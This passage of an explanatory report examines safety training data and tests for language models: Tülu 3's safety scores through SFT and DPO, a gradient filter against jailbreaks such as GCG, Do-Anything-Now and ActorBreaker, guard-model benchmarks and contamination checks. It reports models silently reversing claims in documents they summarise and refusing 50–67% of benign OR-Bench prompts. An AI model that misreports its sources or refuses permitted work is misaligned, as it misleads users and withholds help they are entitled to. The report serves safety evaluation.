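| 8 billion parameters | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| 70 billion | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| 405 billion | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

DPO lowered the score at every size. Reinforcement learning, which uses no safety data, lowered it slightly in the two smaller models and raised it slightly in the largest.

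The finished Tülu 3 models are still fairly safe by these tests. At 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, they score higher than Meta's own assistants, which are built on the same pretrained models and score 75.2 and 76.5. Tülu 3 has no lead at 405 billion, where Meta's model scores 86.8.

The 8-billion-parameter model's average combines a large drop on one test with a small gain on another. On Do-Anything-Now, whose prompts tell the model to play a character without rules, its score fell from 88.3 after SFT to 62.0 at the end of training. On XSTest it rose from 90.4 to 93.3. Added up over the six tests, the model lost about 46 points, 26 of them on Do-Anything-Now, so most of the loss came from one style of disguised request. If the rise on XSTest comes from fewer refusals of safe prompts, the model may have become more willing to answer in general, which helps with harmless requests and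 hurts with disguised ones.

Ai2 chose its preference data mainly by average performance, a method that favors data that lowers safety if it raises the other scores by more. Safety is one of twelve scores in the average. During DPO, the smallest model's safety score fell by 5.9 points, which lowered its average by only half a point. Its chat score rose from 12.4 to 33.5 in the same stage, which raised the average by 1.8 points.

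It is unclear why the preference data weakened safety, but either of two factors could be enough to explain it. GPT-4o didn't rate the answers for harmlessness, and safety prompts are probably scarcer in the preference pairs than in the SFT data.

Zahraei and colleagues put both models through DPO, again with and without safety behaviour in the data. The model trained on the full data fell from 88.2 to 80.1, while the filtered one started much lower and fell only from 49.6 to 48.4. DPO therefore seems to reduce the caution a model learned in SFT, even when the preference data still includes safety examples.

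### Tracing the loss to ordinary examples

Harmless-looking data can also weaken safety during SFT itself. In a 2024 experiment by He and colleagues, finetuning a model on 100 selected harmless examples raised the success rate of harmful requests above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. In *Follow the Gradient* (2026), Reddy, Abbas and colleagues searched the whole Tülu 3 SFT mixture for such examples.

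Their method compares gradients. An example's gradient lists how its loss would change with a small change to each of the model's parameters, and training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. After one small training step of size $\eta$ on example $a$, the loss on another example $b$ changes by roughly

$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta \, (g_a \cdot g_b),$$

where $g_a$ and $g_b$ are the two gradients. If their product is positive, training on $a$ also makes the answer in $b$ more likely. A sum about sharing out apples could therefore make a lock-picking tip more likely, even though it never mentions locks. A filter that reads only the text would have no reason to flag it.

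Full gradients are far too large to store for 939,343 examples, so Reddy and colleagues compressed them. They used a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, and only its last four blocks of layers. A random projection shrank each layer's gradient to a 32-by-32 grid, which they approximated with two lists of 32 numbers, $u$ and $v$. That leaves 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. The similarity of two examples is then

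$$s(a,b) = \sum_{\ell} (u_\ell^a \cdot u_\ell^b)(v_\ell^a \cdot v_\ell^b),$$

summed over the layers $\ell$. Processing the whole mixture took about an hour on eight H100 chips.

The researchers did the same for 43,469 unsafe answers from PKU-SafeRLHF and grouped these into clusters. They scored each Tülu example by its similarity to the clusters, removed the 20% that scored highest, and called the remaining 80% SafeTulu.

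The method was first tested on a case with a known cause. Models finetuned to write insecure code can start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In one such model, the method scored an insecure-code example higher than a secure one 86.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. In another, the figure was only 60.4%. How well gradients reveal the cause evidently depends on the model, which is a reason for caution about a filter built with a single small model.

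### Which examples the filter removed

For comparison, Reddy and colleagues had a language model rate every Tülu example for unsafe content from 0 to 5, then removed the 20% rated most unsafe. The table shows how much of some Tülu datasets each method removed.

| Dataset | Removed by gradients | Removed by the content rating |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 41.0% | 44.3% |
| WildJailbreak | 39.4% | 32.8% |
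| No Robots (general requests) | 31.9% | 20.2% |
| School mathematics from OpenMathInstruct 2 | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| WildChat | 18.7% | 28.2% |
| Ai2's synthetic mathematics problems | 17.2% | 15.6% |
| Aya (multilingual) | 11.7% | 19.2% |
| NuminaMath | 7.9% | 15.4% |

Reddy and colleagues draw attention to narrative arithmetic, meaning problems that follow quantities through a story. Among Ai2's synthetic mathematics problems, the filter removed these more often than problems that set up and solve equations. One removed example has a lawmaker dividing resources equally among five community centres. But the mathematics dataset lost 17.2% of its examples overall, less than the 20% lost by the full mixture, so mathematics isn't an especially large source of removals.

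The same caution applies to failed computer programs, another category the researchers single out. Within NuminaMath, the filter removed examples containing a Python error message at about 1.7 times the average rate, but it still removed only about 13% of them.

One tentative explanation from the researchers is that short, direct answers reinforce a habit of immediate compliance. But the removed examples were clearly shorter in only six of the eleven main datasets, and they call all these patterns "suggestive rather than established". A stronger test would be to remove only the narrative arithmetic and train again.

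The top two rows are more surprising because a filter meant to protect safety removed about 40,000 examples from two safety datasets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix. These datasets make up 11% of the mixture but 21% of the removals.

Some of the removed examples may be helpful answers to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Answering "How do I kill a Python process?" might produce gradients similar to those from answering a question about killing a person, so a method that compares gradients might not separate the two. The method may also tend to remove curt refusals. One removed example refuses a request about illegal pornography in a single line, while a retained one declines to help with dogfighting and suggests lawful activities with dogs. Two examples can't establish a pattern, but the removed WildJailbreak examples were 21% shorter than the retained ones.

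### What retraining on SafeTulu showed

Reddy and colleagues finetuned four models on the full mixture, on SafeTulu and on several other reduced versions, three times each. They then attacked the models with GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes a model more likely to comply with a harmful request when added to it. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

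| Model | Full mixture | Random 20% removed | Content rating | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 7.0 |

SafeTulu gave the best result for every model. The headline figure of "up to 22%" is a relative reduction for the three smaller models, and the largest absolute drop was 10.7 points. Removing examples at random achieved almost half the improvement for the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

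SafeTulu also helped against ActorBreaker, an attack that approaches a harmful subject gradually over several turns by asking about related people and things. It lowered the attack's success rates by 3 to 7 percentage points, but they stayed between 36% and 43%. Against the largest model, GCG succeeded 7% of the time and ActorBreaker 38%, so ActorBreaker, the more natural attack, remains a serious problem.

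The models lost little ability. Apart from Qwen, no model's score changed by more than 2.3 points on any of six tests of knowledge, instruction-following, mathematics, programming and medicine. Qwen improved on all six, but it also improved on all six when the researchers removed examples at random, so the improvement can't be credited entirely to the gradient filter.

The models also did not become safer by refusing more. On OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, the refusal rate fell slightly for three models and rose slightly for the fourth. But all the rates were high, at 50–67% even with SafeTulu. If the filter did remove many of the contrastive examples that prevent over-refusal, losing them did no visible harm here.

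The advantage over the content rating depends on how much data the researchers removed. For the smaller Llama model, they also tried other amounts:

| Share removed | Attack success, content rating | Attack success, gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| 5% | 36.3 | 35.0 |
| 10% | 35.0 | 33.7 |
| 20% | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| 40% | 43.0 | 39.0 |

At 10%, the two methods differ by less than the uncertainty in the results. At 20%, the gradient filter still removes examples that are better left out, while the content rating apparently starts to remove data that supports safety. At 40%, the gradient filter has the same problem. A developer would need to repeat this search for another model or mixture, because the scores alone don't show the best place to stop.

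The experiment also covers only SFT. Since Tülu 3's safety scores fell further during DPO, the gain from SafeTulu could shrink or disappear in a fully trained assistant. Reddy and colleagues used a single set of unsafe answers as their target and did not test for specific faults such as flattery.

### When a cautious model rewrites its source

Zahraei and colleagues filtered Tülu to study a different drawback of safety training. They wanted to know whether a model summarizes a document accurately even when it contains false or offensive claims. Someone checking health rumours, for instance, needs an accurate account of each one.

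They wrote 940 pairs of short documents that resemble research announcements. The documents in each pair differ only in their main claim. One might say that infants should sleep on their backs, and the other on their stomachs. A summary counts as faithful if it reports the claim unchanged, with or without a clearly separate disclaimer. The faithfulness gap is the percentage of faithful summaries for claims the model should agree with, minus the percentage for claims it should reject.

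The table compares their retrained 8-billion-parameter models. "Safety topics" are health and scientific misinformation and social bias, and all gaps are in percentage points.

| Training | Gap on safety topics | Gap on facts and mathematics | Gap on contested opinions | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, full data | 17.1 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 9.7 |
| SFT, safety behaviour removed | 14.9 | 10.3 | −0.5 | 8.7 |
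| SFT and DPO, full data | 40.4 | 20.8 | −0.9 | 21.8 |
| SFT and DPO, safety behaviour removed | 32.9 | 25.0 | 0.2 | 20.2 |

Removing safety behaviour narrowed the gap on safety topics by 2.2 points after SFT and 7.5 points after DPO. Across the 386 document pairs on these topics, those are net differences of about 8 and 29 pairs. The SFT result could easily be noise, but the DPO result is harder to dismiss as noise.

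Safety training seems to play a smaller role in unfaithfulness on these topics than Zahraei and colleagues claim when they call it a primary driver. In their own figures, more than four-fifths of the final gap remains after the filter has removed the safety behaviour, and DPO still more than doubles the gap. On facts and mathematics, the filtered model is somewhat less faithful after DPO.

The researchers propose that the preference pairs treat faithful summaries of objectionable documents as harmful. For Tülu, the truthfulness ratings are a more likely explanation, because GPT-4o rated responses directly for truthfulness but not for harmlessness. A judge scoring truthfulness may mark down an accurate summary of a false claim. Zahraei and colleagues' tests of the reward model that Ai2 released with Tülu 3 partly fit this explanation. For documents with plainly false facts, such as the Sun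 orbiting the Earth, the reward model preferred the faithful response in only 23% of pairs. However, it did so in most pairs for false mathematics, so the explanation is incomplete.

Ai2's released models show the same jump at DPO. At 70 billion parameters, the overall gap rose from 4.2 to 31.2 points. On the objectionable versions of documents about safety topics, the share of faithful summaries fell from 90.9% to 36.3%. In 46.9% of cases, the model reversed what the document said without indicating any change.

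The model's safety average fell from 94.4 to 89.0 in the same stage. So DPO made the model more likely to give harmful answers and less likely to report an objectionable claim accurately, and a single scale from permissive to cautious can't describe both changes.

Better preference pairs can fix part of the problem. When Zahraei and colleagues repeated the DPO stage on 1,119 pairs in which the faithful summary was the chosen answer, the overall gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. They did not test how this affected the model's safety or other skills.

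The size of these effects depends on the documents, which the researchers designed to sound authoritative. They also tested seven other models on 328 real posts containing health misinformation. When simply asked for a summary, the models were unfaithful to 37–46% of the posts, mostly by softening the claims. They reversed claims in only 2 of 4,592 responses. The reversals in Tülu 3 are therefore a poor estimate of how often users would encounter them. A language model assigned all the labels, but its faithfulness labels matched the majority of five human annotators on all 100 summaries in a sample.

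### Judging a mixture by its safety subset

The number of safety prompts in Tülu 3 is a poor predictor of how safe the finished model will be. The three safety sets account for 18 points of the safety average after SFT, but other parts of the mixture also make the model more cautious, and the preference data then undo some of the effect. More safety examples don't guarantee a safer model either. Models trained on SafeTulu resisted attacks better than models trained on the original mixture, although SafeTulu contains about 40% fewer examples from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix.

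A developer comparing mixtures should therefore train a model on each full mixture, through every stage, and test it after each stage. The tests should include ordinary tasks on sensitive material. Ai2's eleven tests of other skills showed almost no loss in performance from the safety data, but none measured whether the model would accurately summarize a document that contradicted its own answers.

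## What can a safety test built from these datasets measure?

Developers use a held-out part of HH-RLHF to test reward models and the OpenAI moderation set to test guard models. Ai2 judges models trained on Tülu 3 with six separate safety tests, some of which come from the same sources as the training data.

### HH-RLHF: predicting a worker's choice

A reward model gets a pair in the HH-RLHF test split right if it scores the chosen answer above the rejected one, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy measures how well the model predicts what Anthropic's crowdworkers chose, not how well it recognizes safe answers. If both answers in a pair give burglary tips, the model still counts as correct when it prefers the one that the worker found less harmful.

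Even an ideal reward model would fall well short of 100%, because people disagree about many of the pairs. The 63% agreement between workers and Anthropic's researchers gives a rough idea of the limit, if we treat the researchers as extra workers. When a share $p$ of people prefer one answer, two people who choose independently agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2.$$

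A model that always picks the more popular answer matches a randomly chosen worker with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + |p - \tfrac{1}{2}|$. Two extreme patterns both produce 63% agreement:

- People split about 75 to 25 on every pair. The ideal model then scores about 75%.
- Everyone agrees on 26% of the pairs, and people split evenly on the rest. The ideal model then scores only 63%.

All other patterns put the limit somewhere in between. Anthropic's own reward models scored 67–74%, depending on the batch, so they may already have been close to that limit. A new model that scores a point or two higher may have better judgement, or it may have learned more of the workers' habits. A reward model that always agreed with Anthropic's researchers would score about 63%, so the test would rank it below both Anthropic's models and the new one.

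Wrong labels also shrink the measured differences between models, just as they shrink the score gaps that a reward model learns. With 25% of labels flipped at random, models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% score 70% and 65%. Telling them apart then takes at least four times as many pairs as it would with correct labels.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes the same problem in other benchmarks. When the researchers inspected suspicious test items by hand, they found some with no stable best answer, such as pairs of nearly equivalent responses. Such pairs can still be useful for training, where errors average out over many examples, but they make poor test items because each label is used as the correct answer when scoring a benchmark. The researchers also found that mistakes in old preference labels reappear in newer benchmarks that reuse those labels.

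The helpfulness and red-teaming pairs in the HH-RLHF test split also need separate scores, because a combined score can hide a serious fault. Suppose a reward model gets 72% of the helpfulness pairs right but only 35% of the red-teaming pairs. If helpfulness pairs make up 73% of the test, as they do of the whole release, the combined score is 62%. That looks mediocre, but the model prefers the wrong answer on most of the pairs that concern safety.

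Researchers can train reward models on HH-RLHF and test them on other data. In 2026, Tanwar and Atanasova compared theirs on XSTest and other outside tests. Such tests are better than HH-RLHF for finding out whether a reward model has learned anything beyond the workers' preferences.

### Several ways to reduce eight flags to one label

Most tests of guard models use a single label, safe or unsafe, so researchers must reduce the OpenAI set's eight flags to one. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) and *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) count a text as unsafe if any flag is positive. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) list seven of the flags in their rule, leaving out graphic violence. This omission can change a text's label only if the text has the graphic violence flag without the general violence flag, which OpenAI's notes allow.

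The counts differ too. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* lists 1,158 safe and 522 unsafe texts (31% unsafe). Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *GSPR*, list 1,142 safe and 415 unsafe texts (27% unsafe), which is 123 fewer than the first paper's total of 1,680. They may have dropped texts that belong to several categories, because their guard model names only one category per text, but this wouldn't explain the 16 missing safe texts.

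Some scores in *GSPR* don't fit its counts either. For gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open guard model from OpenAI, Li and colleagues report an accuracy of 82.7% and an F1 score of 76.6. To get both scores on 1,557 texts, the model would have to correctly flag about 440 unsafe texts, but the count includes only 415.

These differences are large enough to affect rankings. Llama Guard 3 has an F1 score of 80.0 in *GSPR* and 78.7 in *PolyGuard*. That 1.3-point gap is slightly larger than the gap between the two best guard models in *PolyGuard*. A developer should therefore compare guard models using scores from the same paper.

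Plain accuracy is especially easy to misread. Given the counts in *GSPR*, a filter that labels every text safe would be right 73% of the time, which matches the accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8b, a guard model from Alibaba. But the filter's F1 score would be zero, while Qwen3Guard-8b's is 66.7.

Some papers keep the categories separate until a later step. *ShieldGemma* has its model judge each type of harm by OpenAI's definitions, then combines the results. *LionGuard 2* (2025), which presents a multilingual content filter, converts the flags into its own categories. It relabels harassment as "insults", although a message telling a whole office to ignore someone is harassment without an insult. It also puts ordinary erotica and sexual content involving minors at level 2 of a single sexual category, so the converted labels can't be used to test whether a filter tells them apart. Scoring each flag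 separately, as *LLM Performance Predictors* does, preserves these distinctions.

Papers can also misreport where the texts came from. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees* describes them as user prompts from OpenAI's API, the service through which customers use its models, but OpenAI left customers' text out of the public set. A reader who believes this description could take a good score as evidence that a guard model works on real requests.

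Kumar and colleagues translated the set with Google Translate and tested guard models on the translations. MD Judge had the highest F1 score in English, 79.9, but fell to 61.5 on the translations. Llama Guard 3 fell only from 78.7 to 74.0 and took first place. Machine translation may have changed the meaning of some texts, but a good score in English doesn't guarantee a good one in other languages.

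### Classifiers tend to do best on their own categories

Markov and colleagues compared their 2022 classifier with Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores online comments for toxicity. The table gives AUPRC, and an asterisk marks a category that matched the test's label only approximately.

| Test data | Label | Perspective | OpenAI's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation set | Sexual | 0.871* | 0.970 |
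| | Hate | 0.691 | 0.797 |
| | Violence | 0.520 | 0.737 |
| | Harassment | 0.390* | 0.619 |
| Jigsaw comments | Toxic | 0.977 | 0.930* |
| | Obscene | 0.950 | 0.835* |
| | Insult | 0.881 | 0.855 |
| | Threat | 0.749 | 0.614* |
| | Identity hate | 0.664 | 0.689 |
| TweetEval (tweets) | Hate | 0.596 | 0.647 |
| | Offensive | 0.792* | 0.702* |
| Stormfront (forum posts) | Hate | 0.875 | 0.905 |

OpenAI's classifier and Perspective were each good at finding what their makers had defined. OpenAI's classifier scored higher in every comparison on OpenAI's data, and Perspective scored higher in four of the five on Jigsaw's, even though OpenAI had trained its classifier on half of Jigsaw's training data. The results on the other two datasets are more informative because neither company wrote the labels. OpenAI's classifier was better at finding hate in both, and Perspective was better at finding offensive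 tweets, a category that OpenAI's taxonomy lacks.

A company can lose this advantage by changing its definitions. When Kumar and colleagues ran OpenAI's current moderation service on the 2022 set, it had an F1 score of 74.4, lower than three open guard models from other developers. One likely reason is that the service now also looks for advice on committing crimes, which is not labelled harmful in the 2022 set.

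OpenAI reports better results for the same service. The table compares them with those of the 2022 classifier, again as AUPRC.

| Category | 2022 classifier | Newer service |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.970 | 0.950 |
| Hate | 0.797 | 0.790 |
| Violence | 0.737 | 0.875 |
| Harassment | 0.619 | 0.832 |
| Self-harm | 0.807 | 0.841 |
| Sexual/minors | 0.764 | 0.872 |
| Hate/threatening | 0.727 | 0.711 |
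| Violence/graphic | 0.606 | 0.822 |

The two columns may come from different tests, which could explain part of the large gains in harassment and violence. OpenAI links to the 2022 file as its test data, but it also reports scores for five categories that have no flag in that file, such as instructions for self-harm, so it must have added labels or used other texts. AUPRC also depends on how common a category is, because a classifier that ranks texts at random scores roughly the category's share of the test. If OpenAI relabelled the texts under broader definitions, more texts would count as positive, and some scores could have risen without any improvement in the classifier.

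### Misses and false alarms

A combined score doesn't show which mistakes a filter makes. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, separated the two kinds of error on about 1,400 items from seven benchmarks, half of them harmful and half harmless. The OpenAI set was not among the seven. Four of the general-purpose models show how far the errors can diverge:

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
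|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |

Hu also tested four dedicated guard models: Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Aegis. All four flagged fewer harmless items than the average general-purpose model, which flagged 33% of them. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed most of the harmful items from BeaverTails. Some of those misses would be correct for a developer whose policy is equally narrow.

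The training data for WildGuard and Aegis overlapped with two of the benchmarks, so Hu reported the affected results separately. Tests on the OpenAI set could have the same problem because its texts and labels have been public since 2022. Li and colleagues left commercial models out of their comparison on that set because they couldn't check the models' training data.

The error rates also depend on the wording of the test. Each general-purpose model chose between option A, to flag the item, and option B, to leave it alone. When Hu swapped the two letters, the more common type of error changed in four of twelve combinations of model and benchmark. All four involved OLMo 2 or Gemma 2, so OLMo's low rate of false alarms may partly reflect a bias toward one letter.

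### From the test set to real traffic

The share of harmful texts also affects how useful a filter looks. If a filter catches a share $c$ of harmful texts and wrongly flags a share $f$ of safe ones, and the base rate is $\pi$, its precision is

$$\frac{\pi c}{\pi c + (1 - \pi) f}.$$

Suppose a guard model catches 80% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. These rates are realistic. If the counts in *GSPR* apply, the scores for Llama Guard 3 imply that it caught 77% and wrongly flagged 5%. Here is what the invented guard model would do with 10,000 texts at the base rate of the OpenAI set and at the 3.4% that OpenAI found in its production traffic:

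| | OpenAI set (31% harmful) | Production (3.4% harmful) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts caught | 2,480 | 272 |
| Safe texts wrongly flagged | 345 | 483 |
| Share of flags that are right | 88% | 36% |

The guard model is equally good in both columns, but in production almost two out of three flags would be wrong. For 88% of its flags to be correct again, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.4%. The OpenAI set is too small to measure such a low rate reliably. At 0.4%, the model would wrongly flag about five of the 1,158 safe texts, and a count of five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 1%.

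The base rate can also change which filter is better. Given the rates in *Safety-Flag*, Qwen2.5 32B would make 155 errors per 1,000 texts at a base rate of 31%, and OLMo 2 would make 235. At 3.4%, Qwen would make 183 and OLMo 113. But a filter that flagged nothing would make 34, so counting errors is a poor way to choose when harm is rare. A developer has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If it is ten times as bad, Qwen is the better filter even at 3.4%.

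Real traffic may be easier to handle than these examples suggest, because the harmless items in several of the seven benchmarks resemble harmful ones, unlike most ordinary messages. To find out, a developer has to label a random sample of the product's own traffic.

### Tülu 3's six safety tests

The tests for Tülu 3 measure what an assistant does when it gets a request. Lambert and colleagues combined six:

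| Test | Prompts | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 321 harmful requests, on subjects such as cybercrime, weapons and copyright | Refuse |
| Do-Anything-Now | 300 HarmBench requests inside role-play instructions | Refuse |
| JailbreakTrigger | 400 requests that use 13 kinds of disguise | Refuse |
| WildGuardTest | Plain and disguised requests from the test part of WildGuardMix | Refuse |
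| WildJailbreakTest | 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless requests, all disguised | Refuse the harmful ones and answer the rest |
| XSTest | 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe look-alikes | Refuse the unsafe ones and answer the rest |

The safety average gives each test equal weight, and only XSTest and WildJailbreakTest reward helpful answers. A model that refused every request would score 100 on the other four tests and 44 on XSTest. It would score 50 on WildJailbreakTest if the harmful and harmless sets count equally, or 90 if every prompt counts equally. Its average would be 82 or 89, close to the 85.5 of the finished 8-billion-parameter Tülu model. The average alone therefore can't rule out blanket refusal, though the Tülu model's XSTest score of 93.3 does.

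WildGuard classifies each answer by whether it is a refusal, which is not quite the same as whether it is safe. A model asked about the neighbour's lock could reply, "I can't help with that, but most front doors open with a pick and a small wrench." A judge that relied on only the first half would give this answer the top score. A judge might also count a careful partial answer, such as general information about how locks work, as compliance even if it gives a burglar nothing useful.

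Lambert and colleagues also tested only one answer per prompt, which the model wrote by choosing the most likely token at each step. Chatbots usually add some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. A model that refuses a harmful request 19 times out of 20 would pass this test, but someone who repeated the request could still get a harmful answer.

Two of the tests, WildGuardTest and WildJailbreakTest, have the same origins as 100,000 of Tülu's training prompts. At 70 billion parameters, they decide whether Tülu 3 beats Qwen 2.5, a similar-sized model from Alibaba:

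| | Tülu 3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 98.9 | 93.1 |
| WildJailbreakTest | 86.2 | 66.0 |
| Average of the other four | 86.2 | 90.8 |
| Average of all six | 88.3 | 87.0 |

This reversal doesn't prove that Qwen is safer, because its developers have not published their finetuning data, which could include prompts from any of the six tests. At the smaller size, Tülu 3 still leads when the two related tests are excluded, averaging 83.9 against 77.2 for Qwen and 74.8 for Meta's Llama assistant.

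XSTest is not fully independent either, because the WildGuardMix researchers used its ten categories as a guide when they had GPT-4 write harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A model trained on those prompts has seen the types of question in XSTest, even if it has never seen the questions themselves.

### No unseen safety test

Lambert and colleagues divided their tests into a development group, which guided their choice of training data, and an unseen group, whose scores they did not look at until the models were finished. The unseen group covers every skill except safety, so all six safety tests were in the development group. Repeatedly choosing training data based on test scores can fit a model to those tests.

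An unseen test can reveal weaknesses that a development test misses, as the Tülu researchers found when they tested how well models follow precise instructions. Their development test, IFEval, checks 25 types of constraint, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. For the unseen test, they wrote 52 new constraints, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu model scored 82.4 on IFEval but only 24.3 on the unseen test, and other developers' models also did much worse on the new constraints. The researchers concluded that models generally overfit to IFEval, though the new constraints may also be harder.

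Nobody knows whether Tülu's safety scores would fall as far on new tests. The closest evidence comes from the multi-turn ActorBreaker attack, which is unlike any of the six tests and succeeded more than a third of the time against the models that Reddy and colleagues trained on filtered Tülu data.

### How Ai2 looked for leaked test prompts

Lambert and colleagues checked for contamination, the overlap between training and test data, by looking for shared 8-grams. An 8-gram is a run of eight consecutive tokens. The check has three steps:

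1. Find every token in a test prompt that belongs to an 8-gram also present in a given training prompt.
2. Count the two prompts as overlapping if this covers more than half of the test prompt's tokens.
3. Count a training dataset as contaminated if it overlaps with more than 2% of the prompts in any test.

The researchers dropped any dataset that was contaminated with an unseen test. If a dataset overlapped with a development test, they dropped it if that didn't hurt performance much, and otherwise removed only the matching examples. WildChat lost 5.4% of its examples, WildGuardMix 1.1% and WildJailbreak 0.7%. WildChat may have lost a larger share because users pasted in popular role-play instructions, which would match Do-Anything-Now prompts even if the harmful request at the end was different.

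An invented example shows what the check can catch. Count each word as one token, and suppose that this is a test prompt:

> How do I open the lock on my neighbour's front door while she is away?

| Training prompt | Longest shared run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How do I open the lock on my neighbour's **back** door while she is away? | 9 words | 60% of the test prompt matches, so the prompts overlap |
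| How do I open the lock on **our** neighbour's front door while she is away? | 7 words | Nothing matches |

Both training prompts differ from the test prompt by one word. In the second, the change falls in the middle and leaves seven matching words on either side, so the check finds no overlap. It also can't match a prompt shorter than eight tokens, which matters for tests with short questions, and it would miss a complete paraphrase. The researchers tried comparing numerical representations of meaning to catch paraphrases, but found it difficult to distinguish a reworded prompt from one that was only on a similar subject.

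Under the 2% threshold, a training dataset could contain exact copies of six of the 300 Do-Anything-Now prompts, or 44 of the 2,210 in WildJailbreakTest, without counting as contaminated. The check covers only users' messages, because the researchers often replaced the answers. It also doesn't cover the text on which Meta pretrained the underlying Llama models.

Even if the training data contains no copies of the test prompts, a model can learn to recognize their style of disguise when the same software disguised the prompts in both sets. It would then do well on WildJailbreakTest but still comply with harmful requests disguised in ways the software never uses.

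### Claims a developer could make

The last column lists the conditions for each claim that the tests support and, for the other claims, the evidence a developer would need.

| Claim | Do the tests support it? | Conditions or further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Our reward model predicts Anthropic's crowdworkers better than yours." | Yes | Separate scores for helpfulness and red-teaming, and a gap too large to be chance |
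| "Our reward model knows which answers are safe." | No | A safety label for each answer, as in BeaverTails |
| "Our filter finds the harms in OpenAI's 2022 taxonomy." | Yes, for English text like that in the set | A score for each category, and no training on the 1,680 texts |
| "Most of our filter's alarms will be right." | No | A random sample of the product's traffic, labelled under the product's own policy |
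| "Our assistant refuses familiar kinds of harmful request and still answers harmless ones." | Yes | Separate scores for harmful and harmless prompts |
| "Our assistant will resist new attacks." | No | Attacks that played no part in choosing the training data, including some over several turns |
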